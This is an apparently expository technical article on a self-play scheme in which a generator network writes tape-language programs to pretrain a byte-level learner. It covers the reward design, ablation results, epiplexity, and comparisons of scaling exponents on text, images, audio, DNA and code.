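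The penalty *D(g, u)* measures how far the generator's distribution *g* has moved from *u*, the distribution of uniformly sampled programs. It is meant to prevent collapse, in which the generator keeps writing the same few well-rewarded programs and stops finding others.

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(*g(x)*/*u(x)*) over the programs the generator writes. With this measure there is an exact formula for the distribution that best balances score against drift. Yao and colleagues use the formula with the previous version of a model as the reference. With uniform sampling as the reference, it becomes

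$$g^*(x) = \frac{u(x)\, e^{A(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal generator is thus the universal prior with each program's probability raised or lowered according to its score. Each extra symbol divides *u(x)* by 19, so a program one symbol longer than another needs a score higher by β ln 19, or about 2.9β, to be equally likely. If β were 0.1, that would be 0.29 standard deviations.

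Under this formula, no program's probability falls to zero, so the sampler remains universal. In practice, the generator never reaches *g\**, because the scores change as the learner does.

The last term, **imitation of rewarded programs**, directly raises the probability of programs in the pool, as if they were correct answers. The weight *wᵢ* makes the increase larger for programs with higher rewards. Because the term contains no ratio, it works at full strength even on a program that the current generator would almost never write. For example, if a mutation produces an excellent program that the generator had a one-in-a-billion chance of writing, the generator can learn from it without first having to write it itself.

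Imitation can also steady the training. Yao and colleagues show that imitating samples from an older version of a model is roughly equivalent to penalising the model for moving away from that version. Favouring samples with high rewards keeps the model close to the best of its past behaviour rather than all of it. This may provide some of the restraint that the loose clipping doesn't.

### How much each safeguard contributes

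Cowsik and colleagues tested variants of the reward and replaced the generator with uniform sampling, but they did not remove mutation, replay or imitation one at a time. Their results show that the combination works, though some of the parts may contribute little. The reasons given above for including them are mostly arguments about what should help.

Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026), in *EliteReplay*, did separate two similar parts in another setting. They used reinforcement learning to train a pretrained language model with 4 billion weights to write database queries. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model repeat one way of solving each problem. Before training, they used a MAP-Elites search to build an archive of different kinds of correct queries. During training, they added an imitation term, with 5% of the total weight, that kept the model practising on the archive. They then counted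 the different correct strategies in 128 attempts at a question.

| Training method | Different correct strategies | Correct on a single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Archive, imitated throughout training | 9.1 | 52.5% |
| Ordinary correct samples, imitated throughout | 7.4 | 51.7% |
| Archive, imitated only before reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 56.9% |

Reinforcement learning without an archive also gave 3.0 strategies. Most of the gain in variety therefore came from continuing the imitation during training, and carefully selecting the examples added less. The model that practised on the archive only before training produced less variety but was more often right on a single attempt.

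These results make it plausible that the imitation term helps keep the generator's programs varied. They provide less evidence about mutation and the niches, because the model that Moussa and colleagues trained could already write many kinds of correct query. The archive was used to preserve them, whereas a generator with random weights first has to discover good programs.

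## Rewarding the generator: telling useful exercises from noise

A bad reward would waste the generator's updates and cause mutation and imitation to produce more of the wrong programs. The reward needs to be high when what the learner learns from a program's output is useful beyond that output, and the researchers had to calculate it without natural data.

### Why difficulty is a poor reward

The simplest reward is the learner's prediction error, which would push the generator towards sequences that the learner can't yet predict. Cowsik and colleagues first considered this, but the generator could then earn high rewards forever by printing random bytes, as the program `+[>,.<]` does. The learner's loss on the output of other programs can exceed 8 bits per byte for a while, if it makes confident mistakes, but training corrects those mistakes.

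A filter that removed pure noise wouldn't solve the problem. The program `+[.++>,.<]` prints the odd numbers with a random byte after each one. Once the learner can predict the odd numbers, half of the bytes add almost no error and the other half add 8 bits each, so the average error stays at about 4 bits per byte. The generator could make any program harder in this way without adding anything to learn.

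Self-play systems for reasoning do reward difficulty, but they limit it to problems that the model can sometimes solve. In *Absolute Zero*, a language model proposes coding problems and then attempts each one several times, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for proposing the problem is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

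A problem that the model solves in four of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.5, one that it solves only once gets 0.875, and an impossible problem gets 0. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to problems that the model can solve but rarely does, although the paper describes it as favouring moderate difficulty.

This rule wouldn't keep noise out of pretraining. If the learner had to predict a coin flip, it would be right half the time, and the reward would stay near 0.5. The rule works better for coding problems because their answers follow from the code.

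A generator can exploit a reward for difficulty even when every answer can be checked. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight language model to prove mathematical statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. One copy of the model wrote practice problems related to 3,323 target problems, and another tried to solve both the practice problems and the targets. The reward for a practice problem was similar to the one in *Absolute Zero*, except that it was also zero for the easiest 30% of problems in each batch. The researchers multiplied this reward by a score from a third copy, the Guide, which judged whether the problem was relevant to its target and clearly stated.

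When the researchers removed the Guide, the problem-writer drifted towards long, convoluted statements. More than 80% of its problems ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the target problems. The solver solved more of these practice problems than it had with the Guide, but it made less progress on the targets. The researchers estimated that with unlimited training it would solve 65.5% of the targets without the Guide and 67.1% with it. This 1.6-point gap is small, since they treat differences below about 1.1 points with caution.

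Cowsik and colleagues couldn't use a Guide. A Guide can judge whether a problem is clear and relevant because it has already trained on a great deal of mathematics, but both networks in their study start with random weights, so the reward has to come from the learner's own training.

### Rewarding progress instead of difficulty

An older line of research rewards improvement. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, reviews work on artificial curiosity that began in 1990 with a system that sought out whatever its predictor got wrong. Schmidhuber replaced that reward in 1991, because such a system can get stuck on noise, or on anything else too complicated for its predictor. The later reward depends on how much the predictor improves. In its simplest form it is

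$$r = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h)$$

where *h* is the data seen so far and *C* is the number of bits needed to encode it with the help of a predictor, before and after the predictor has learned. It is important to test both versions on the same data, since otherwise a switch to easier data would look like progress.

Suppose *h* is a thousand bytes long. If it is noise, encoding it takes about 8,000 bits with either predictor, so the reward is zero. If it is all zeros and the old predictor has already learned that pattern, encoding it takes almost no bits with either one, and the reward is also zero. If the bytes follow a rule that the predictor is still learning, encoding them might take 5,000 bits with the old predictor and 3,000 with the new one, for a reward of 2,000. Schmidhuber's examples of the two dull extremes are a screen full of white noise and a dark room.

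Measuring progress directly, by testing the learner on a large body of data before and after every exercise, would be very slow, so researchers look for faster substitutes. Graves, Bellemare and colleagues compared several in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (2017). One, prediction gain, is how much the network's error on a sample falls after it trains on that sample.

Prediction gain has a bias towards noise. The gradient *g* is the list of numbers that says how quickly the error would rise if each of the network's weights increased. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, and the error on the sample falls by roughly the size of the step times the squared length of *g*. Averaged over many samples from the same source, that squared length is

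$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g\rVert^2 = \lVert \mathbb{E}\,g\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Var}(g)$$

The term with the average gradient measures real progress, which would also show up on new samples from the source, while the variance measures adjustments that fit only the sample at hand. For example, if a network has a single weight and the source's gradient is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, the average gradient is 0, so the weight has no net movement in the long run. Each sample still appears to produce progress because the average squared gradient is 1.

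Testing on a second sample from the same source removes the bias but makes the measurement less steady. In experiments by Graves and colleagues, ordinary prediction gain was still the most consistent signal for networks trained in the usual way. They also found that choosing tasks uniformly at random was surprisingly hard to beat. But their tasks came from sets that people had designed, such as 20 types of question about short stories. Uniform sampling works much less well when most of the tasks it draws are programs that print nothing of interest.

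### The alignment reward

Cowsik and colleagues compare the gradient on a program's output with the change in the learner's weights over many rounds. If θₑ stands for the learner's weights in round *e*, the reward for a program with output *yᵢ* is

$$r_i = \left|\, \nabla L(y_i;\theta_e) \cdot P_e\,(\theta_{\lfloor e/2 \rfloor} - \theta_e) \,\right|$$

The symbol ∇*L* is the gradient of the learner's error on that output. The bracket contains the learner's weights from halfway back through training minus its current weights. *Pₑ* multiplies each entry of that difference by a scaling factor. The dot multiplies corresponding entries of the two lists and adds up the products.

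To see why this measures usefulness, imagine moving the learner's weights slightly back towards their old values. If the error on a program's output would rise, the learner's recent changes have been helping it with that program, and training on the program would push the weights further in the direction they have been moving. If the error wouldn't change, either the program is unrelated to what the learner has been learning or the learner has nothing left to learn from it.

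Suppose a learner has only two weights, which were (1.3, 0.4) in round 500 and are (1.0, 0.5) in round 1,000. The old weights minus the new ones are (0.3, −0.1). Multiplying these differences by scaling factors of 1 and 2 gives (0.3, −0.2).

| Program | Gradient | Sum of products | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues recent learning | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.15 + 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Unrelated to recent learning | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.06 − 0.06 | 0 |
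| Already mastered | (0, 0) | 0 + 0 | 0 |

Training moves weights against the gradient, so training on the first program would lower the first weight and raise the second, just as the previous 500 rounds did. The second program has a moderate-sized gradient, so training on it would also change the learner, but in a direction unrelated to those rounds.

Without the scaling factors and the absolute value, the reward would estimate Schmidhuber's progress (the old error on a sequence minus the new one) from the slope of the error at the current weights. Over half a training run this is a poor approximation, but the inaccuracy is useful. If the learner had learned nothing about a program by the halfway point but has since mastered it, the true difference is large, but the slope and the reward are close to zero because more practice would be pointless.

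**The look-back.** The comparison always starts from the halfway point of training so far, which is round 500 in round 1,000 and round 4,000 in round 8,000. Cowsik and colleagues expect lessons from reusable patterns to build up over such a period, while the effects of unlearnable details cancel out. For example, if 500 updates each push a weight one unit in the same direction, it moves 500 units. A weight pushed up or down at random each time typically ends up only about √500, or 22, units from where it began. After a single update, both weights have moved one unit, so they can't be told apart by how far they moved. Schmidhuber described the same effect in the 1991 curiosity system, where noise gave the predictor wildly varying targets but changed its weights little in the long run.

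A window that always began at round 0 would average over even more updates, but it would always include the learner's early mistakes, whereas the moving window eventually drops them.

**The scaling factors.** These come from AdamW, the method that updates the learner's weights. AdamW keeps a running average *v* of each weight's squared gradient and divides the weight's step by the square root of that average:

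$$P = \frac{\text{learning rate}}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A weight whose gradients are usually around 0.01 therefore gets a factor ten times as large as one whose gradients are usually around 0.1. Without such factors, the few weights with the largest gradients could dominate the reward.

Cowsik and colleagues found the scaling important, although they don't report results without it. They cite similar evidence from *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model learned to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that a second model, GPT-2, would acquire a chosen property by training on the paraphrases. In one experiment, the property was a pattern in GPT-2's weights that formed a QR code. The reward measured how much each paraphrase contributed to the property. This worked when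 the calculation accounted for how Adam, the method on which AdamW is based, updates weights. It failed when the calculation assumed plain gradient descent, even after the researchers tried up to 14 learning rates. The calculation for Adam includes more than a scaling factor for each weight, so the result supports Cowsik and colleagues' scaling only indirectly.

For the largest learner, keeping a separate gradient for each of 1,024 programs would mean storing about 25 billion numbers. Cowsik and colleagues avoid this with forward-mode automatic differentiation, which calculates how fast the error changes in one chosen direction without computing the whole gradient. The reward uses only that one number for each program.

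### What the reward can get wrong

The learner moves in a direction that depends on the programs it has trained on, and the reward is then higher for programs that continue that movement. The formula doesn't ensure that this direction is useful for text or images. If the learner spent many rounds on an unusual family of programs, more programs from that family would receive high rewards until the learner had mastered them.

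Other researchers avoid this circularity by choosing the direction themselves. *CompassPlay* (2026), a self-play method for reasoning models, compares the gradient on a proposed problem with the gradient on reference tasks that represent the abilities the developers want to improve. For coding, the reference tasks are a fixed set of problems with known solutions. This gives the reward a clear target but requires the kind of outside data that Cowsik and colleagues wanted to do without.

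*CompassPlay* also differs in dividing the sum of products by the two lengths, which gives the cosine of the angle between the directions. Without this division, a longer gradient can score higher even if its direction is no closer to the target. In the two-weight example, a gradient of (4, 5) gives a sum of 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2, slightly more than the 0.19 for the program that continues recent learning, but its cosine is only 0.09, compared with 0.98 for that program. Some preference for large gradients may be desirable, since a program with a tiny gradient would change the model little, however well aligned it is. Cowsik and colleagues don't report a test of the cosine.

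Using the absolute value also rewards two further kinds of program. One kind would undo recent learning. In the example, a gradient of (−0.5, 0.2) gives a sum of −0.19, and taking the absolute value gives the same reward as before. A negative sum means that the learner's recent changes have made it worse at this program. The reward may therefore bring back material that the learner is forgetting, which could be helpful, but it may also favour programs that pull the learner in opposite directions.

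The other is noise. Each random output has its own gradient, which sometimes points slightly along the learner's path and sometimes slightly against it. If the sums are +0.01 and −0.01 equally often, they average zero, but their absolute values average 0.01, so noise always receives some reward. This reward should be small compared with that for a well-aligned program whose gradient is equally large, because in a network with a million weights, a random direction is usually almost at right angles to any given one.

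### What happens when the reward changes

Cowsik and colleagues chose this reward after trying several at small scale, so the reasoning above is partly an after-the-fact explanation. To test the reward, they trained learners with 1 million weights using altered versions of it. For each version they trained four learners from different random starting weights, averaged their predictions, and measured the error on 256 sequences from each of ten datasets. The table gives the error in bits per byte for web text, classical melodies and the small photographs in CIFAR-10.

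| Reward | Text | Melodies | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment reward | 5.34 | 2.20 | 5.96 |
| Signed: no absolute value | 5.06 | 2.21 | 6.14 |
| Shuffled: rewards swapped at random among programs | 5.96 | 3.26 | 7.14 |
| Last step: look-back of one round | 6.39 | 3.35 | 7.22 |
| Loss difference: fall in error after one update | 7.40 | 4.14 | 7.59 |
| No generator: uniform sampling | 7.75 | 7.09 | 7.83 |
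| Negated: reward multiplied by −1 | 10.62 | 11.00 | 10.59 |

The results for the absolute value are mixed, although Cowsik and colleagues conclude that it is useful. The signed reward was better on text, by 0.28 bits per byte, and slightly better on C code. It was worse on the other datasets, though by only 0.01 on melodies. The comparison also changes more than the reward, because only programs with positive rewards can enter the archive or influence the imitation term. The signed version therefore keeps programs with negative scores out of both.

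The shuffled version is the most informative. It keeps each round's reward values but assigns them to the wrong programs, so they no longer indicate which programs are useful. If the reward were responsible for all of self-play's advantage, shuffling should have raised the error to that of uniform sampling. On text, the error was 7.75 with uniform sampling, 5.96 with shuffled rewards and 5.34 with the real ones. Self-play with shuffled rewards therefore kept (7.75 − 5.96)/(7.75 − 5.34), or 74%, of the improvement. The same calculation gives 78% for melodies and 37% for photographs. Cowsik and colleagues don't report these percentages, which are calculated here from their published errors.

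Much of the gain over uniform sampling must therefore come from other parts of the loop. A likely explanation is that the archive keeps supplying long, deeply nested programs for mutation, which uniform sampling rarely produces, and imitation trains the generator to write more programs like them. Neither process uses information about the learner.

The real rewards still did better than the shuffled ones on all nine datasets other than random bytes, where both scored 8.02, close to the minimum of 8. The real rewards mattered most for photographs and for 16-bit sound recordings, where the shuffled rewards kept only 27% of the gain, and least for code and artificial arithmetic sequences. The learners had 1 million weights, and the balance could differ in larger ones.

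The shorter look-back and the loss difference did worse than shuffled rewards on all three datasets in the table, partly because training sometimes broke down. Two of the four last-step learners finished with errors of 6.4 and 6.5 on text, and the other two with 10.6 and 11.1. The researchers left out one loss-difference run that stopped in round 2,587. The remaining three had errors of 7.0, 9.8 and 12.3.

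Averaging the predictions limits the damage from a failed learner. Two good learners out of four contribute half of the average, so the averaged probability is at least half of what they would give on their own, and halving a probability adds 1 bit to the error. The failed last-step learners can therefore have added at most 1 bit per byte, which is nearly the whole gap of 1.05 bits on text between the last-step and standard rewards. The table shows that a one-round window makes training less reliable, but it is weak evidence of how good the reward is when training succeeds. The evidence against the loss difference is somewhat stronger, because even its best learner had an error of 7.0 on text.

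The negated reward produced errors well above the 8 bits of uniform guessing. Cowsik and colleagues take this as evidence that the reward reliably separates better programs from worse ones. A generator rewarded most for the least alignment can write programs that the learner has already mastered, such as those that print only zeros. The learner would then become very confident in a few simple predictions whatever the input. The results fit this explanation, since the error was about 10.6 bits on text, code, photographs and random bytes alike. But negation also makes every reward zero or negative. Under the published rules, this empties the archive and switches off imitation, which may also have contributed to the poor result.

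### Does the generator get better?

The ablations compare learners that trained alongside their own generators. To test the generator separately, Cowsik and colleagues collected the programs it wrote at different stages and used them to train new learners that had not taken part in the self-play. They judged each collection by its epiplexity and by the new learners' errors on natural data.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, introduced epiplexity to measure how much structure a learner with limited computing power can find in data. Their definition considers every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit *T*. It selects the one that gives the shortest total description, counting both the program's own length and the bits needed to encode the data *X* with its help:

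$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\left\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 P(X)\right] \right\}$$

The epiplexity is the length of that program, |*P\**|. The remaining bits look random to an observer with that much time. For noise, the best program gives every byte the same probability, so it is short and the epiplexity is low. A simple repeating pattern also has low epiplexity, because a short program predicts it perfectly. Epiplexity is high only when a long, elaborate program predicts the data better than a short one can.

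Nobody can search through all such programs, so researchers estimate epiplexity from the training of a neural network. They add up the amount by which the network's error on each new batch exceeds the error that the finished network would have on it:

$$\text{epiplexity} \approx \sum_i \left[ L(\text{batch}_i;\theta_i) - L(\text{batch}_i;\theta_{\text{final}}) \right]$$

with each error in total bits. On a graph of error against training time, this is the area between the curve and its final level. The following invented figures show how it works for a network that trains on four million bytes:

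| Data | Average error in each successive million bytes | Estimated epiplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0 |
| All zeros | 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 million bits |
| Complex patterns | 7, 5, 4, 3 | 4 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 7 million bits |

Finzi and colleagues demonstrated the difference with cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that change by a fixed rule based on their neighbours. They trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. The models' error fell almost at once under rule 15, which produces a simple periodic pattern, and hardly fell under rule 30, which produces apparent chaos. It fell slowly throughout training under rule 54, the only one of the three that gave high epiplexity. The three rules are about equally short, so the length of a generating program is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from its output.

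Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the area method is a crude estimate. They also developed a more rigorous method, which takes two to ten times as long. The area method usually gives values several times higher, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful for any particular task, so the errors on natural data matter too.

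Cowsik and colleagues built each collection of programs by choosing an endpoint in the generator's training and sampling from 16 evenly spaced saved versions up to that point. Each collection held 4.19 million programs, about 262,000 from each version. They then trained four new learners, each with 1 million weights, for one pass through each collection, using the same amount of data every time. They also sampled a collection from the untrained generator.

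At later endpoints, epiplexity was higher and the new learners' errors on text, sound and images were lower. The generator had therefore learned to write programs that help learners in general, not only the one it trained with. The programs came directly from the generator, with no mutants or replayed programs included, so the improvement was in the network itself.

The experiment doesn't show that the order of the programs matters, because each new learner trained on a collection that didn't change in response to its progress. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the alignment reward. A generator trained with shuffled rewards might improve by the same test, since it would still learn by imitation to write livelier programs. Cowsik and colleagues don't report that comparison.

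## Testing the learner on real data

A learner trained only on the output of tape-language programs might predict only that kind of output well. To find out, Cowsik and colleagues tested theirs on very different kinds of data that can all be stored as bytes: web text, photographs, speech, melodies, DNA, mathematical proofs and source code.

### From files to bytes

Text and code need little preparation. The researchers took web pages from DCLM-Baseline, a filtered collection for training language models, and kept only the text. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, each English letter, space or punctuation mark takes one byte. The C code is a single file of about 1.17 million bytes, including comments, copyright notices and indentation.

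The proofs come from set.mm, the main database of Metamath, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The researchers removed the explanations written for human readers, leaving labels, formulas and strings of letters that abbreviate the proof steps. The learner only has to predict the next character, not find or check a proof.

The photographs are from CIFAR-10. Each is 32 by 32 pixels, which makes 3,072 bytes at three bytes per pixel. To turn a two-dimensional picture into a one-dimensional string of bytes, the researchers had to choose an order, and they tried two. The interleaved encoding gives the red, green and blue values of the first pixel, then those of the second, and so on. The planar encoding gives all 1,024 red values, then all the green ones, then all the blue ones.

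Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the colours (200, 120, 40) and (202, 121, 40). The interleaved version is 200, 120, 40, 202, 121, 40. In the planar version, 200 and 202 are next to each other, and the 120 comes 1,024 bytes after the 200. A learner that always predicted a value close to the previous one would do fairly well on planar photographs and badly on interleaved ones, where the most similar value is usually three bytes back.

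The speech set contains 4,890 one-second recordings, mostly of single spoken words. The original files store the height of the sound wave 16,000 times a second as a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767. To fit each height into one byte, the researchers added 32,768, divided by 256 and dropped the remainder. Silence becomes 128, and a height of 1,000 becomes 131. They also tested 16-bit audio, which keeps the fine detail but needs two bytes for each height.

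For the melodies, they chose 40 well-known classical pieces and reduced each to one note at a time. Each byte covers a sixteenth note. A value from 0 to 127 starts a note of that pitch, 128 holds the previous note, 129 is a silence and 130 ends the piece. Beethoven's Fifth Symphony opens with three short Gs and a long E flat, which become 67, 128, 67, 128, 67, 128, 63, 128, 128 and so on.

The DNA set is the first 33.6 million letters of a file based on the human reference genome. Lowercase letters mark repetitive stretches, so the case tends to stay the same for many letters in a row.

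### How much of each sequence the learner sees

The learner starts each test sequence knowing nothing about it, and can use only the part it has already seen. The main text of the study gives the networks a context of 4,096 bytes. But the appendix describes cutting the DNA, speech, proofs and C code into separate records of 255 bytes. The two lengths cover very different amounts of material:

| Data | 255 bytes | 4,096 bytes |
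|---|---|---|
| English text | about 45 words | about 700 words |
| Speech, one byte per height | 16 milliseconds | 256 milliseconds |
| Melody | 64 quarter notes | 1,024 quarter notes |
| Planar photograph | 8 rows of one colour | the whole picture |

Even the longer context holds only a fraction of a spoken word.

Short records also raise the average error. If the learner has 100 extra bits of error at the start of each sequence while learning which byte values occur in it, that adds 0.39 bits per byte to a 255-byte record but only 0.02 to a 4,096-byte one. Errors on short and long records therefore aren't directly comparable.

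### Fitting a curve to the errors

The researchers trained networks of several sizes, all with fewer than 25 million weights, on up to 34.36 billion bytes of program output. They measured the error on each natural dataset as computing power grew.

Computing power can be spent on a larger network or on more training data. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each byte, so a network with 1 million weights and 24 billion bytes of data takes about as much computing power to train as one with 24 million weights and 1 billion bytes. Small networks usually do better on small computing budgets because they get through more data, and larger ones overtake them as the budget grows. The compute-optimal frontier is the lowest error that a network of any size reaches at each budget, and the researchers fitted their curves to it. The natural data thus help determine which network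 size counts at each budget, though they never update a network's weights.

As in the reward tests, the researchers averaged the predictions of a group of learners, called an ensemble, and measured the error of the average. Averaging lowers the error, so a single learner would typically score somewhat worse than the published curves. For example, if two learners assign probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16 to the correct byte, their errors are 2 and 4 bits, or 3 on average. The average of the two probabilities is 5/32, which gives an error of only 2.68 bits.

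The curves have the form

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-b}$$

where *C* is the computing power and *L* is the error. *E* is a floor that the error approaches but never reaches, *A* sets the scale, and *b* is the scaling exponent. Each dataset has its own values of all three.

For web text, *b* is 0.123. Using ten times the computing power multiplies the error above the floor by 10^(−0.123), or 0.753, which removes about 25% of it. An error 1.6 bits above the floor would fall to 1.2 bits above it, then to 0.9 after another tenfold increase. Halving the error above the floor takes about 280 times the computing power.

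Nobody can measure the floor directly, so the fitting procedure estimates it together with the exponent, and each estimate affects the other. Suppose ten times the computing power lowers an error from 4 bits to 3.5. With a floor of 0, the exponent is log₁₀(4/3.5), or 0.058. With a floor of 2, it is log₁₀(2/1.5), or 0.125, which is more than twice as large. A curve long enough to show the error levelling off narrows down the floor, but a short one leaves a wide range of possible values.

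### Comparing the exponents with those of ordinary training

Cowsik and colleagues compared their exponents with published ones for networks trained directly on each kind of data. The third column below follows from the second.

| Data | Exponent in self-play | Error above the floor that 10× compute removes | Published exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 25% | 0.048 to 0.099 |
| C code | 0.116 | 23% | 0.17 |
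| Python code | 0.113 | 23% | – |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 26% | 0.17 |
| Photographs, interleaved | 0.066 | 14% | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Photographs, second encoding | 0.145 | 28% | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Speech, 8-bit | 0.260 | 45% | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| Audio, 16-bit | 0.141 | 28% | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| Melodies | 0.249 | 44% | – |
| DNA | 0.435 | 63% | 0.01 to 0.06 |

The researchers describe their exponents as broadly similar to the published ones, "if a bit higher". They take this as a cautious sign that much of what networks learn from natural data may be structure that other sources share. That would be striking, because the learner has never trained on any of these data. But the comparison is much looser than it looks in the table.

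The lower figure for text, 0.048, comes from *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020). It describes OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models, and the fit has no floor because, according to Henighan and colleagues, even the largest language models of the time didn't allow a meaningful estimate of one. Leaving out a floor lowers the exponent, as in the example above, so this figure can't fairly be compared with 0.123.

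The upper figure, 0.099, does allow for a floor. It comes from Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, who trained networks with 8 million to 6.7 billion weights on seven kinds of data. They fitted separate terms for the number of weights, *N*, and the number of training tokens, *D*:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

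Cowsik and colleagues converted this into a single exponent for computing power, which is proportional to *N* × *D*. On the best split between the two, the last two terms stay in a fixed proportion, since otherwise it would pay to move some computing from one to the other. Both then shrink at the same rate:

$$b = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

For text, α is 0.18 and β is 0.22, so *b* is 0.0396/0.40, or 0.099.

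The newer *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) reports 0.34 for both α and β on text, which makes *b* equal to 0.17. For images it reports 0.50 and 0.51, which makes *b* about 0.25. By these figures, networks improve faster when they train directly on text or images than through self-play. Whether self-play's exponents are "a bit higher" therefore depends on which published fits they are compared with.

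The exponent also depends on how the data is represented. Henighan and colleagues shrank the same web photographs to three sizes and found exponents of 0.19 at 8 × 8 pixels, 0.16 at 16 × 16 and 0.10 at 32 × 32. CIFAR-10 photographs are also 32 × 32, so 0.10 is a sensible comparison. The lower figure for images, 0.065, is less suitable because Aghajanyan and colleagues had their networks predict codes from a list of 8,192, each standing for a patch of the picture, instead of individual colour values. They also turned speech into 50 codes a second, whereas the learner predicts thousands of wave heights. The published exponent for mathematics comes from computer-generated problems, which are quite different from Metamath proofs.

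DNA has by far the largest gap, with an exponent at least seven times as large as the published ones. Aghajanyan and colleagues treat 1/2 as the upper limit for both α and β, which would limit *b* to 0.25. The exponent for DNA is far above that, which suggests that it measures a different kind of improvement. The gap therefore doesn't show that self-play teaches a model DNA better than training on DNA does.

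DNA's small alphabet is a likely explanation, since most of the drop from 8 bits per byte comes from learning which values occur. A network trained on DNA learns this almost immediately, and researchers then measure its slow progress on the remaining patterns. The self-play learner spends much more of its training learning which values occur. The same effect may raise the exponents for melodies, which use at most 131 of the 256 values, and for 8-bit speech, in which quiet passages stay close to 128.

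The two exponents for photographs, 0.066 and 0.145, are another reason for caution. They differ even though both encodings contain the same pictures and, according to the appendix, the order of the bytes had no appreciable effect on how well the learner predicted them. This could happen if the errors were similar but the fitted floors differed. In that case, a twofold difference between exponents may reflect little more than uncertainty in the fits. Most of the differences between self-play and ordinary training on text, code and images are no larger than that.

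Networks with the same exponent can still have very different errors. Suppose two networks both have an exponent of 0.12, but one has a floor of 1 bit and the other a floor of 4. Each tenfold increase in computing power removes the same share of their error above the floor, but the second network can never get below 4 bits. For networks that train on natural data, Henighan and colleagues interpret the floor as the amount of randomness in the data. In self-play, the floor also includes everything that a network can learn only from natural data, such as the words of English.

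### Fixed programs and random grammars

Cowsik and colleagues also compared two sources of artificial data that do not involve self-play. With one of them, the universal prior, the learner's error on natural data fell much more slowly as computing power grew.

The gap was already wide among the smallest learners, the ones with 1 million weights from the reward tests. This table adds five datasets to the three given there:

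| Data | Self-play | Universal prior |
|---|---|---|
| C code | 4.16 | 7.92 |
| Formal proofs | 3.38 | 7.39 |
| DNA | 2.29 | 3.02 |
| Speech, 8-bit | 2.27 | 3.93 |
| Audio, 16-bit | 5.02 | 6.08 |

The universal prior did worst on code, where its error was barely below the 8 bits of uniform guessing. It did better on DNA, which uses few values, and on 8-bit speech, which stays close to one value. The learner seems to have learned from this prior to detect when a sequence uses a narrow range of bytes, but little else.

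The second comparison used random grammars. Each grammar is a set of replacement rules with probabilities. For example, a grammar might replace the symbol S with "a S b" 60% of the time and with "c" 40% of the time. It would then produce "c" with probability 0.4, "acb" with probability 0.24 and "aacbb" with probability 0.144. These sequences are nested because every "a" has a matching "b", like opening and closing brackets.

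Cowsik and colleagues drew a new grammar for each training sequence. Each grammar had between 2 and 16 byte values, up to eight replaceable symbols and up to four rules per symbol. They applied the rules repeatedly to make "words" of up to 64 bytes, then joined these into a sequence of 4,095 bytes. Every sequence repeats material from one small grammar, so the learner has to infer from the sequence itself which values and combinations are likely.

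Random grammars beat self-play on text and code, but self-play did substantially better on images, music, audio and speech. Cowsik and colleagues expected the grammars to do well on language-like data because people designed this kind of grammar to describe nesting, which is common in both sentences and programs.

The grammars are probably weak on the other data because a byte value in a grammar is only a label, so 120 is no closer to 121 than to 7. In photographs and sound recordings, neighbouring values tend to be numerically close, and a predictor must use that to do well. The tape language has instructions that add and subtract 1, so its programs often print values that change gradually. Melodies also tend to move in small steps between nearby pitches.

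A simple source with no generator, reward or program pool produced a better text predictor than self-play did. The argument for self-play is that it works across more kinds of data without anyone deciding in advance which patterns matter. The comparison supports that argument, but it covers only one design of grammar. A fixed mixture of random grammars and gradually changing sequences might do well on both groups of data, and Cowsik and colleagues don't report testing one.

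### How good the predictions are

A falling error shows progress, but the learner may still predict poorly. Cowsik and colleagues tabulate exact errors only for ensembles of learners with 1 million weights. Larger learners reach lower errors, but these small ones can be compared with simpler methods.

The computer scientist Matt Mahoney has ranked compression programs on a large extract from English Wikipedia for about 20 years. The sizes that Mahoney, in *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, lists for its first 100 million bytes correspond to these errors:

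| Method | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Treating all byte values as equally likely | 8 |
| Using only how often each byte value occurs | about 5.1 |
| gzip, a common compression program | 2.9 |
| nncp, which trains a transformer on the file as it compresses it | 1.2 |

nncp compresses the full billion-byte extract to 0.85 bits per byte. For comparison, *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2006) cites a 1950 estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that written English contains about 1 bit of information per character.

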